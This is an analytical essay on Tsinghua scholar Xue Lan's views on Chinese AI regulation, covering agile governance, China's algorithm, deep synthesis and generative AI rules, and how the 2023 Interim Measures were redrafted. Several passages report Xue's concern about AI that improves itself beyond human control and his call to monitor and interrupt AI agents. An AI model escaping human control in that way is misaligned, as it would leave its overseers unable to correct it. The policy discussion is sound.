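# Xue Lan on China's AI regulation and a national AI law

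## Xue Lan and the Chinese rules on AI

Xue Lan (薛澜) is a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing and chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. He argues for what he calls agile governance, meaning quick and partial rules that regulators work out with companies and revise as the technology changes. China has no single statute on AI. Since 2022, its ministries and agencies have brought in separate rules for different uses, starting with the algorithms that recommend videos and news, followed by synthetic media, then chatbots and other generative AI, and in 2026 AI companions.

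### Xue's posts and his committee

Xue took his doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University and returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua, according to Schwarzman College's profile, *薛澜*. He then spent 18 years in the leadership of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, the last ten as dean. He is now dean of both Schwarzman College and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). I-AIIG's *XUE Lan* lists his fields as science and innovation policy, crisis management and global governance. He therefore comes to AI as a student of how governments cope with new technologies and emergencies, rather than as a lawyer or a builder of AI systems. That background shows in a 2026 speech on putting AI to use in society, translated in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), in which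 he gave far more time to the roads, driving licences and traffic lights that made the car usable than to any Chinese regulation.

He also holds several advisory posts close to the state. He is a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists him as one of two professors in a group on a strategic advisory committee that first met in November 2017. A fellow member told a Chinese newspaper that the committee's job was to give the government professional guidance on AI, above all on developing the industry. Xue is also an independent non-executive director of SenseTime, a Chinese AI company listed in Hong Kong, according to an undated profile on The Org, a website that compiles company organisation charts. A company filing would be better evidence, but the directorship is relevant when weighing his views on how firmly to regulate the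 industry.

Xue's most relevant post is chair of the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee. China's Ministry of Science and Technology set it up in February 2019 according to Liu's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019), or in March according to New America's *Translation* (2019). Xue described its task as researching policy recommendations on AI governance and finding areas for international cooperation. It began with seven members, five from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two from companies, the online retailer JD.com and the facial-recognition firm Megvii. The committee makes recommendations but does not make law, and its name is on none of the binding rules described below. Liu's description of it, for the state broadcaster CGTN, as "the AI branch of the Chinese government" is therefore badly misleading.

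The committee's best-known product is a set of governance principles dated 17 June 2019. The eight principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, security and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. Most are general, but the privacy principle calls for limits on each stage of handling personal data and for a way to withdraw consent. Under agile governance, the committee asked for respect for the "natural laws" of AI's development, continual improvement of management methods throughout a product's life, and research into risks from more advanced AI in the future. The document sets no penalties and does not say who would enforce it. Zhang (2019), in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, reported that experts expected the principles to guide scientists and lawmakers.

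The principles are a joint text, so they are evidence of what Xue was ready to publish as chair but may not be in his own words. When he spoke to Zhang, he discussed the problems that AI had raised, including data privacy, machine ethics and "deepfake" videos. Another member, Li Renhan of Shanghai University, told Zhang that AI experts should talk with legislators and entrepreneurs to produce timely rules, which is close to Xue's later position.

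### Who issues what

Chinese rules have ranks, and a lower rule may not contradict a higher one. The constitution ranks highest, followed by laws, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes. Next come the State Council's administrative regulations, and then departmental rules, which ministries and agencies make within their own fields, often jointly. The many notices and guidelines that Chinese lawyers call normative documents rank lowest. In *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, 方 uses this ranking to explain the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, which is the main higher authority for the lower-ranking rules on online content.

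China's AI rules rank low in the legal hierarchy. The lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) describe them in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* as departmental rules and normative documents within the framework of three general laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

A rule's legal rank affects the penalties for breaking it. Under the 2022 algorithm provisions, the largest fine is 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) where no higher law supplies a penalty. According to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026), the maximum under the Cybersecurity Law is now 10 million yuan, for operators of critical infrastructure whose failures have especially grave consequences. A comprehensive AI law, which Chinese legislators and scholars have discussed for years, would have the same rank as the Cybersecurity Law.

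### The rules from 2017 to 2023

The first national document in the series is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017. It is a plan, not an administrative regulation. It sets goals for the state, including making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but imposes no duties on companies. It also calls for officials to manage AI's social effects as well as its technical side. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the work on the plan, and Xue's committee followed from it two years later.

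Binding rules began with the algorithm provisions, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021). The order is dated 31 December 2021 and took effect on 1 March 2022, though some databases date it 4 January 2022, when the agencies made it public. The Cyberspace Administration, which is the national internet regulator, signed it with the ministries of industry and public security and the agency that regulates markets and competition. The provisions cover any online service in mainland China that uses algorithms to generate, personalise, rank, filter or dispatch information, including short-video feeds, search engines and the systems that food-delivery apps use to assign orders.

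Providers must tell users that they use an algorithm, publish its basic principles, and let users switch off personalised recommendation. They may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices. The translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Translation*, includes notes on the changes between the draft and final text. The final version added a ban on algorithmic fake news and a role for the market regulator, and dropped a clause against "discriminatory or biased user tags".

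The same provisions created algorithm filing, which every later rule on AI services has reused. It applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which the provisions do not define but which plainly refer to services that can sway many people or bring them together. Within ten working days of starting such a service, the provider must submit its name, the algorithm's type and use, a self-assessment report on the algorithm and a public description through an online system. If the file is complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry, and the provider must then show the number on its website or app. Under the text of the provisions, filing is a registration rather than a licence, because the service is already running and the regulator checks whether the file is complete. The same providers have a separate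 duty to carry out a security assessment.

The deep synthesis provisions, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), came next. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them jointly with the ministries of industry and public security in an order dated 25 November 2022, and they have been in force since 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for using AI or virtual reality to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Deepfakes were the obvious target, but the definition, settled five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, also covers question-and-answer dialogue. China therefore had a binding rule that covered chatbots before it had one written specifically for them.

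The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), as translated in AGORA, mainly impose duties on identity and labelling. Providers must verify users' identities, for instance by phone or identity-card number, before letting them publish. If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must prompt the user to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent. Content that could mislead the public needs a conspicuous label, which nobody may remove. The provisions also extended the filing requirement to "technical supporters", the firms that supply the technology behind someone else's service.

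The Interim Measures (Cyberspace Administration of China, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) are the rule written for generative AI. They are dated 10 July 2023 and took effect on 15 August. The agency had circulated a stricter draft that April. Seven bodies signed the final text, more than signed any of the other rules: the Cyberspace Administration, the planning commission, the broadcasting regulator and the ministries of education, science, industry and public security. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which founded Xue's committee, signed none of the other rules described here. The Cyberspace Administration leads on all of them. The committee is therefore formally tied to a ministry with a modest part in this rule-making.

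The Interim Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Providers must train their models on data from lawful sources and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must keep out illegal content, such as incitement to subvert the state and obscenity, and are legally responsible, as producers of online content, for what their systems generate. Services that can sway public opinion need a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The Measures set no fines of their own. Where higher laws specify no penalty, the authorities can issue warnings, criticise providers publicly, order corrections and, in serious cases, have the service suspended.

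### Additions in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 labelling measures detail a duty that the deep synthesis provisions had only outlined. Four agencies issued them on 7 March through the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025). This is a notice rather than a numbered order, which suggests that the measures have the lower rank of a normative document. They took effect on 1 September, together with a mandatory national standard on how to make the labels. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) gives the text in English. Providers must add a label that people can see or hear and a second one in the file's metadata, and platforms must check uploads for the metadata label. A provider may supply content without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the provider must then keep the logs for at least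 six months.

AI entered a national law soon afterwards. According to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. The Library of Congress reports that the new Article 20 promises state support for research, training data and computing power. The full Chinese sentence, quoted in 金 (2026), *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*, also covers ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Both parts describe what the state will do, and the article puts no new duty on developers. In his 2026 speech, Xue described the revision more generously, as formally bringing AI into the country's cybersecurity legal framework. He also listed the dedicated rules on deep synthesis and generative AI among the institutions that AI needs, but did not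 assess how well they work.

The newest rule covers what its drafters call human-like interactive AI. Five agencies issued it on 10 April 2026, with effect from 15 July. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) contains a full Japanese translation. The rule applies to services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Customer-service bots, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt unless they do this. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm. Services need a security assessment at launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The filing requirement also applies,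 now with a yearly check. An official of the regulator cited possible harm to minors and risks to health among the reasons for the rule (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*).

### Where Xue's views are on record

Xue has put his views on regulation in speeches, press interviews and academic papers, which carry different weight. The papers give the fullest argument, but he often writes with colleagues, so the views in joint papers are not his alone. Interviews are shorter, and their content depends on the outlet. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a long conversation with him at the end of July 2026. Open criticism of a rule in force would be surprising there, so its absence means little.

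Several of these sources exist in English only as translations, many of them in the newsletter Pekingnology. Xue reviewed and revised the English text of the 2026 speech himself. In the other sources the translator's choices matter, especially for two terms central to his subject. The official phrase 包容审慎, which describes a regulator's attitude to new industries, is usually translated as "inclusive and prudent", but AGORA's English version of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) uses "tolerant and cautious". The word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". The English version of the 2019 principles uses "safe/secure" to keep both meanings, but most translations use only one, so a passage about "development and security" may concern faulty AI systems as much as threats to the state.

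## Agile governance and his case for quick, revisable rules

Xue explained his argument in June 2026, when Kaiser Kuo, host of a podcast on Chinese affairs, interviewed him at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian. Sinica Podcast released the video as *Agile Governance* (2026). They discussed the pacing problem, in which a technology changes faster than governments can make rules for it. Cars and home-rental apps raised the same problem, but Xue considers AI "really unique", as Kuo records in *Transcript*. He estimates that the wait for a new frontier model, one of the most capable, has shrunk from about six months to a month or two, and sometimes to a few weeks. He also sees AI as reaching further than other technologies, saying that biotechnology matters in certain sectors but that he could think of no area AI would not touch.

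### Giving up thoroughness

Xue argues that officials should issue AI rules quickly, even with gaps, and be willing to change them. To be useful, he says, a regulator must accept a lower standard: "You can't be comprehensive. You can't be accurate on everything." Officials who want to leave no gaps gather evidence, study the problems, draft a comprehensive and exact rule, consult experts and interested parties, and take the rule through due process. Xue objects that this takes so long that AI has changed by the end, and the finished rule fits something companies no longer make.

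Kuo asked how agile governance differed from deregulation or light-touch regulation. Xue answered that the function of governance stays the same and only the methods change, and that governments can learn these methods from industry. He admitted that the phrase is odd, since people think of governance as slow and formal. The concept did not begin with Xue. *Agile Governance*, a 2018 World Economic Forum white paper on policy-making for new technologies, came out fourteen months before his committee included agile governance in its eight principles. Kuo credits him more narrowly, as one of the architects of the concept in Chinese policymaking.

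The strength of the argument depends on what a rule covers. A rule that names a technique or sets a technical threshold will date quickly, but a rule about conduct may last. The deep synthesis provisions, issued days before ChatGPT's release, defined the technology broadly enough to cover chatbots, but officials still had to write the Interim Measures in a hurry and bring them into force within nine months.

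Xue has a stronger example in AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks instead of just answering questions. He discussed them in March 2026 at the China Development Forum, which a State Council research centre hosts each year. According to the China Development Research Foundation's brief of that session (2026), he cited a study of 3,984 "skills", or add-ons, for the popular agent tool OpenClaw that found security problems in 36.8% of them. He wanted regulators to shift their focus from the safety of content to the safety of behaviour, and to replace static controls with boundaries that they adjust over time. The Chinese rules of 2022 and 2023 deal largely with what a system shows or generates, but an agent could empty a bank account without generating any content to label.

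In *Progressive AI regulation*, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan (2026) approves of the same Chinese pattern, in which regulators step in with a targeted rule once a use of AI has begun to cause tangible public concern. Even a quick rule of this kind comes after the trouble has started. That is tolerable where officials can repair the damage and correct the rule, but much less so where they cannot. Xue seems to accept this limit. In an August 2026 television interview, summarised in Yicai's *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026), he suggested technical red lines for AI that improves itself beyond human control, modelled on the international safety standards in nuclear non-proliferation. Such red lines would be of little use if officials expected to revise them every few months, so his case for quick and partial rules is best read as covering ordinary AI risks.

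### The difficulties he listed in 2024

Xue had named five difficulties at the same forum on 24 March 2024, starting with the pacing problem, according to the foundation's brief for that year (2024). The first is that rules lag behind the technology because every law or regulation goes through rounds of argument. The second is that companies do not know what worries the government most, and the government does not know what risks the technology may bring. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter that translated his remarks, calls this "mutual ignorance". The third is that misusing AI takes few resources, while preventing misuse takes many. The last two are international: many organisations with overlapping interests want a part in governing AI and none ranks above the rest, and China and the United States are rivals in the technology.

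In both accounts of the talk, Xue said that preventing misuse costs far more than the harm it might do. If that were always true, it would be a reason not to prevent misuse. He can hardly have meant that, given how much else he said that day in favour of prevention. The defensible claim is that preventing misuse costs more than committing it. For example, a bank must spend far more to block every faked voice than a fraudster spends to make one. Quick rules do little about this imbalance, because introducing a rule early does not make detection cheaper.

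Xue accordingly asked for five remedies: more research on safety, agile governance, self-regulation inside companies, stronger global governance, and cooperation between China and the United States. Of these, agile governance mostly addresses the lag and the mutual ignorance. He repeated the diagnosis that August in a journal article with Wang Jingyu, *人工智能发展的前沿趋势、治理挑战与应对策略* (2024). They recommend "健全监管制度" (a sounder regulatory system) in the Chinese abstract and "adopting agile governance practices" in the English one. Xue and Wang apparently treat the two as much the same, which would make agility a general standard for good regulation rather than a special regime for AI.

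He has also applied the idea to international governance. According to Shine's *Forum highlights challenges and solutions for global AI governance* (2024), he told a Shanghai conference in July 2024 that AI's pace "far exceeds the speed of its regulatory adjustments" and concluded that no single regulatory body could manage AI. In *人工智能国际治理* (2024), he and Zhao Jing, a Tsinghua colleague, proposed that countries first agree on principles and then deal quickly with separate classes of problem. They argue that no country yet has the practical experience to lead.

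### Partnership and light tools

Speed is the first of three parts in Xue's account of agile governance. The second is a change in how regulators and companies see each other. He told Kuo that they should stop behaving as enemies in a game of cat and mouse. In 2024, he had described the usual relationship as one in which businesses try to evade the rules and government tries to catch them. Mutual ignorance makes this relationship harmful. Officials who no longer try to gather all the evidence themselves need the evidence companies already hold, but companies that expect punishment have good reason to withhold it.

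He made the same appeal in August 2026, when he called on government and companies to build safety together. His example was the chip industry of the 1990s, in which Samsung, Intel and other rivals did basic research jointly and then competed over products. This suggests that AI companies could work together on common safety standards, since rivals can share work that benefits them all. It is weaker evidence that they would cooperate with government, because the chip companies were doing research with one another, not helping a regulator write rules that might cost them money.

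The third part is what Kuo's outline of the interview calls "light-touch tools". Xue, Jia Kai and Zhao Jing had worked on the choice of tools in *人工智能敏捷治理实践* (2024), an article in the journal *Chinese Public Administration*. They begin by acknowledging that there is now a consensus on agility in AI governance, but that systematic analysis and practical guidance on how to achieve it are still lacking. Agencies that work through a bureaucratic hierarchy are naturally poor at handling uncertainty. The three therefore propose classifying risks and giving each class its own set of policy tools. They derive the dimensions for this classification by comparing how different fields of AI develop, commercially and technically, and by drawing on the experience of other countries. An official would classify an industry by its characteristics, then choose a combination of tools from the matching set.

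They describe the range of tools as full-spectrum (全谱系), which suggests that it includes heavier instruments as well as light ones. To classify a new kind of AI correctly, officials must already understand a good deal about its risks, and Xue's own list includes their lack of understanding of such risks. The best defence of the scheme is that a wrong first guess does limited harm if the agency can reclassify quickly.

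He is more specific about policy tools in his talks. In 2024 he encouraged companies to regulate themselves and pointed to civil aviation and nuclear power as industries to learn from. Both also have demanding public regulators, so self-regulation there supplements state control. In 2026 he proposed separating AI agents' permissions, monitoring agents throughout and running them in a secure environment, so that people can verify, interrupt and trace what they do. Constant monitoring is not obviously a light form of regulation. He also asked for clear rules on what users authorise and what platforms are responsible for.

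Official policy has also taken up lighter methods. 黄 and 覃, two researchers at the Communist Party's school in Beijing, note in *技术平权视角下适应新业态发展的新型监管方式研究* (2026) that the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan is the first to name sandbox regulation and trigger-based regulation for emerging industries. In a sandbox, a company tests a product under supervision and within limits before general release. Under trigger-based regulation, the authorities intervene only when a defined warning sign appears. 黄 and 覃 would use sandboxes for the unknown risks of a young industry and triggers for the familiar risks of a mature one. The economist Christopher Pissarides, who sat on the same panel as Xue in March 2026, also recommended sandboxes, but only for high-risk uses of AI. These tools fit Xue's preference for light methods, though none of this shows that he put them into the plan.

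### Predictability and the 2021 crackdown

Companies find it hard to plan around rules that change quickly. 刘权 (Liu Quan), a Chinese legal scholar, raised this problem in his 2022 article on inclusive and prudent regulation of new industries, *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*. He favours that approach for much the same reasons as Xue, arguing that traditional command-and-control regulation can stifle a digital economy whose direction nobody can yet predict. But he warns that the approach's flexibility easily creates uncertainty about what the regulator will do next.

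China's technology companies had just been through an extreme swing in regulation. Angela Zhang (2022), in *Agility Over Stability*, describes a shift within a few months from lax and tolerant regulation to strict and aggressive enforcement. In November 2020 Ant Group, the financial affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, was about to hold what would have been the largest share offering in history, but the authorities stopped it 48 hours beforehand. The market regulator then investigated Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan, and fined them a record $3.3 billion in total. In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration opened an investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its shares began trading in New York. Leading Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value, according to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

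Policy then loosened. In May 2022 a vice premier promised support for digital platforms at a meeting of the state's main political advisory body, Caixin Global (2022) reported. By early 2023 Didi was signing up new users again and a senior bank regulator called part of the clean-up "basically complete", according to DigiChina (2023), a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute in Washington, divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four eras: loose, harsh, loose again, and an uncertain period since the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The algorithm provisions and the deep synthesis provisions both date from the harsh era.

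The crackdown is an imperfect test of Xue's proposal, since much of it was sudden enforcement over competition, finance and data rather than revisions to an AI rule. Kuo still raised it with him in Dalian, and his outline frames the question as whether it was a failure of the model or "agility of a different kind". Xue's general argument could support the defence that the crackdown resulted from a lack of agile governance. Under agile governance, regulators should act early, lightly and in contact with companies, whereas these agencies acted late and heavily, and gave investors little warning.

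Angela Zhang's explanation of the lag before 2020 makes the defence harder to sustain. She argues that regulators avoided firm action against the companies because the top leaders wanted growth, and that news of the mounting problems was slow to reach those leaders. When public anger threatened stability, the leaders intervened and every agency rushed to show it was acting forcefully, with little judicial oversight to restrain it. If she is right, a faster procedure would not have prevented the delay, because officials were waiting for a political signal, not deliberating too long. They already had the power to act quickly, and Xue's quick rules would rely on that same power.

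In a keynote on 1 April 2024, Xue himself called for a governance framework that would be "predictable, inclusive, prudent, and agile", in Geopolitechs' translation. He also complained that Chinese investors are short-sighted, and attributed this partly to worry about unstable capital-market policy. This list of four qualities leaves open which should give way when a quick change would disrupt companies' plans. One workable reading is that a rule's content may change often as long as the process for changing it stays the same. Liu Quan's proposals fit this reading: open decision-making, trials before general application, tolerance for honest mistakes by companies and officials, and stronger supervision of the regulators.

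That would still leave the uncertainty that comes from vague duties. Zhipu, the developer of the ChatGLM chatbot, said in a company filing that it could not be sure regulators would always find it compliant, and that this "may expose us to significant legal, financial and operational consequences", according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). Companies routinely include worst cases in such filings, so the statement is weak evidence of actual trouble, but it is more useful for understanding the source of the worry. The rules make Zhipu a gatekeeper against information that the government considers illegal, and what counts as illegal can be unclear even when the wording of the rule stays the same.

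### Company influence on the rules

Partnership also risks regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Angela Zhang found the conditions for capture in China before 2020. Technology companies lobbied the top leadership directly and played rival agencies off against one another, and she counts this lobbying among the causes of lax regulation in those years. She doubted that the crackdown had ended the risk. Her history also shows how far the state can overrule companies when it chooses to, which makes lasting capture less likely than in a country with weaker regulators. But years of leniency could still be followed by another sudden crackdown.

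Xue's own position illustrates how close the parties already are, since he works with people from the companies he describes as partners. He shares his committee with company members, is listed as a SenseTime director, and heads the Tsinghua institute that wrote a report on global AI governance, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, with Alibaba, one of the companies that the rules bind. Such ties are common among policy scholars in this field and prove nothing about his motives.

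There is still a strong case for partnership because regulators need information from companies. If regulators really do not know what the technology can do, keeping companies at a distance leaves them ignorant, and poorly informed rules may suit the largest firms anyway, since they can best afford to comply. Xue has also spoken of involving more than regulators and companies. In March 2026 he paired agile governance with "多元共治" (governance by many participants), and the committee likewise called for shared responsibility in its 2019 principles. Consumers, workers and independent researchers could all check what companies tell the regulator.

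Xue's proposal for quick rules could weaken protection against regulatory capture. The slow process he described to Kuo includes review by outside experts and everyone with a stake in the rule, which gives rival companies and consumer groups a chance to notice that a draft favors one firm. An agency in a hurry will be tempted to shorten these reviews and call the companies it knows. Publishing each draft with a record of whom the agency consulted would guard against this but add some weeks of delay. Liu Quan's open decision-making would cause a similar delay, so a regulator who wanted both speed and protection from capture would have to decide how much delay to accept.

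## Development and security in the existing rules

Xue says far more about how governments should regulate AI in general than about any particular Chinese rule. His recorded remarks on the Chinese rules are short and scattered. They consist of a neutral description, some praise for the rules' speed, and one clear complaint.

### His comments on the individual rules

In his 2026 speech on putting AI to use in society, Xue said that China has introduced "dedicated regulations addressing specific risks" from deep synthesis and generative AI, in Pekingnology's translation. He then said that other countries in the international community are exploring "risk-based, agile governance." He did not call the two Chinese rules examples of this approach, though they are the obvious candidates.

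Xue says almost nothing about the algorithm provisions. He does not name them in the 2026 speech or in the 2024 talks that Geopolitechs translated. In 2024 he raised the risk of e-commerce platforms using customer data to charge people different prices, but he did not mention that the provisions had restricted this practice two years earlier. He mentioned the Interim Measures in the 2024 talks only in a list of government actions, alongside an American executive order and the EU's AI Act.

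He was hardly more specific while the Interim Measures were new. When the draft came out in April 2023, Jane Cai's *AI developers must 'learn to dance with shackles on'* reported his remark that ChatGPT had made people see AI as the leading technology of the fourth industrial revolution, which does not assess the draft. His institute's website also carries a *Science and Technology Daily* article on the final text, Gong's *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance* (2023), but the experts it quotes are Liang Zheng and Yin Ximing, not Xue.

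In his July 2026 *People's Daily* interview, translated in Pekingnology (2026), Xue said that no other country is as proactive in guiding AI, and that when a problem emerges China "quickly introduces relevant laws and regulations". The dates support his claim about speed. The internet regulator published its draft on generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and the rule on AI companions went from a first draft in December 2025 to taking effect in July 2026. However, these are departmental rules, not laws, and they are quick largely because they don't go through the legislature.

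In the same interview he said that the process of introducing a regulatory framework or a law must be "rigorous, cautious, and deliberate", and that governance therefore tends to lag. But a month earlier he had told Kuo that AI regulators have to give up on being thorough. He might mean that laws need slow deliberation while lesser rules can be made quickly, but he has not made that distinction, and in July he described the process for frameworks and laws in the same terms.

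In the August 2026 television interview, Xue discussed a fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024, in which criminals used AI-generated images of company executives to persuade a finance employee to transfer about HK$200 million. According to Yicai, which mostly paraphrases him, Xue said that the government already requires watermarks and labels on AI-generated content, but that such technical measures are far from enough and the deeper problem requires vigilance from the whole of society. The Hong Kong case supports him, because labelling rules bind lawful providers and platforms, and a fraudster will choose a tool that adds no label. Labels help more when honest users share a synthetic video without realising what it is.

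### What development needs

Xue gave his fullest list of obstacles to Chinese AI in the keynote of 1 April 2024. He said China had more than 130 large language models, but many had little originality because they were foreign open-source models in a new "shell" or several such models combined into a bigger one. American export controls had cut companies off from Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. China had plenty of data, but its quality was low, and few firms supplied it in standard form because cleaning it was not profitable. He also thought that investors were short-sighted and that China's lead in published papers concealed a weakness, since ideas still moved in a line from academic research to engineering to products, with too little exchange between the stages.

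By July 2026 Xue placed China "in the leading group" and said that perhaps only it and the United States had the resources to build the largest models. In 2024 he had also named governance as a challenge for the industry's future and called for a predictable and agile framework. But he did not say that any AI rule then in force was holding companies back, and looser rules alone would not have produced chips or clean data.

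Xue does think that rules can help development directly, and his 2026 speech uses the history of the car to explain how. For a decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, cars were status symbols for the rich. Between about 1910 and 1945 they entered ordinary life. Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 to $300, and the United States began building highways in 1916. Filling stations, car loans and insurance followed, along with driving licences, traffic lights and traffic laws. After the Second World War, the car reshaped society through suburbs, shopping malls and the politics of oil. Xue compares today's language models to the engines of the early period. He says AI lacks the rest of the system, including rules on the ownership and circulation of data, liability when AI fails, auditing and certification, and regulatory sandboxes.

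On this view, a traffic law is part of what makes a car worth buying. His medical example fits this well. Reports suggested years ago that AI could read medical images more accurately than doctors, but hospitals still had no good answer to who takes responsibility when a life is at stake. The example of self-driving lorries fits less well. California officials told him the lorries were technically ready for long-haul routes but would spread slowly because the drivers' unions opposed them. A liability rule would not remove that opposition, since the drivers object to losing their work.

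China's existing rules include only part of what Xue asks for. The Interim Measures for generative AI provide for administrative and criminal penalties, but they do not specify who must compensate people harmed by an AI system. Their exemption for services not offered to the public also seems to apply to a hospital that uses AI internally, so they do not resolve the case Xue uses to show why AI needs institutions.

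### Three classes of risk

Xue told the *People's Daily* that AI poses three kinds of risk: malicious use or misuse, loss of control, and systemic risk, by which he means AI's effects on different parts of society. Loss of control worries him most. He thought misuse and loss of control had already begun to emerge, while systemic risk was only starting to appear because society had not yet adopted AI on a truly large scale.

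In 2024 he had sorted risks by who would suffer from them. Individuals faced discrimination, false information and loss of privacy, and society faced upheaval in jobs and incomes. He put social stability and military uses under national security, and the possibility of an uncontrollable AI under the survival of humanity. The 2026 version has no separate class for national security. This matters because, according to Angela Zhang in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the Chinese government acted early on AI mainly because it feared losing control over public discourse. Xue would presumably class that risk as misuse, but it concerns the government's own position as well as danger to the public.

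Xue says "humanity must retain ultimate control" over AI systems, even if people come to think of AI as a partner. He is most concerned about AI that continuously improves itself without human engineers, a stage he said "must be avoided" because nobody would know how capable it might become. When his interviewer asked whether a pause in development could work, he described that danger and did not say yes or no. His most concrete suggestion is the set of technical red lines he proposed in August, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Yicai's own summary points to a difficulty with this model, because people know exactly what nuclear weapons do, whereas much about AI is unknown. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but there is no agreed way to measure how close an AI system is to the point where its makers lose control.

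He looks mainly to social policy to address systemic risk. At the March 2026 forum he called for retraining, support for people who lose jobs to AI agents, social security and public education, according to the China Development Research Foundation. He also told the *People's Daily* that the wealth AI creates should not go only to the companies behind it. Rules on algorithms or chatbots could do little about job losses or the distribution of wealth, so the existing rules deal largely with misuse.

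### From the April draft to the July text

The Interim Measures best show how officials balance development and security, because both the draft and the final text are public. The Cyberspace Administration published the draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It approved the measures internally on 23 May, but did not publish them until 13 July, after six other bodies had agreed to them.

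Wang Ran, of Tianjin University's law school, doubted that China needed the draft, since it so closely resembled the algorithm and deep synthesis provisions, as China Policy reported in *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI*. The requirement that generated content be true and accurate was also controversial, because a language model composes plausible text and no developer knows how to guarantee that it is correct. The Asia Society, in *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, calls the draft "a makeshift effort" to assert control over what the models generate.

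The final text was much milder. Cai Peng (2023), a lawyer at the firm Zhong Lun, printed the two versions side by side in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, and the main changes are these:

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Those who develop or use generative AI products to serve the public | Services to the public only, with an explicit exemption for other research, development and use |
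| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider takes effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Provider guarantees its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider takes effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Illegal output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it, remove it, retrain with no deadline, and report it to the authorities |
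| Users | Real-name checks and a ban on profiling | Neither, but no collection of unnecessary personal information |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Before any service to the public | Only for services that can sway public opinion |
| Penalties where no higher law supplies one | Suspension or termination, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension, with no fine |

Most of the duties that changed now require providers to make an effort rather than guarantee a result. Zhang compares the new standard to negligence, where a company is at fault only if it fails to take proper care. The ban on political content did not soften, and providers still may not generate material that incites subversion or damages the national image, even if they take proper care. Officials were thus much more willing to tolerate factual errors from chatbots than forbidden content.

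A few provisions became stricter in the July text. Regulators can have foreign services blocked for breaking Chinese rules. During inspections, providers must give technical and data support as well as explanations. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, interpret this as a duty to hand over the actual training data and algorithms, though the wording is looser, requiring "necessary" support and assistance.

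The new exemption matters for the risk Xue fears most, loss of control. If a company built a self-improving model and kept it inside its own laboratory, the Interim Measures would not apply, because the company had not offered the model to the public. The draft was unclear on this point because it covered developing products and serving the public together. The July text made clear that such laboratory work was exempt. That made sense for ordinary research in 2023, but any red line on loss of control would have to come from another rule.

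Accounts differ on who caused the changes. Sun and Zeng give much of the credit to comments from companies, including Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and Megvii, and from research institutes tied to the industry ministry. *平衡与发展*, by Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, likewise finds many suggestions from industry and the public in the final text. Zhang sees a compromise after hard bargaining between the Cyberspace Administration and other parts of government that wanted faster development. Such bargaining could have taken place in the seven weeks between internal approval and publication. The two explanations are compatible, since ministries can take up companies' complaints. None of these accounts describes Xue as taking part in the redrafting, and his ties to SenseTime and Megvii do not show that he did.

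### What the redrafting shows about agile governance

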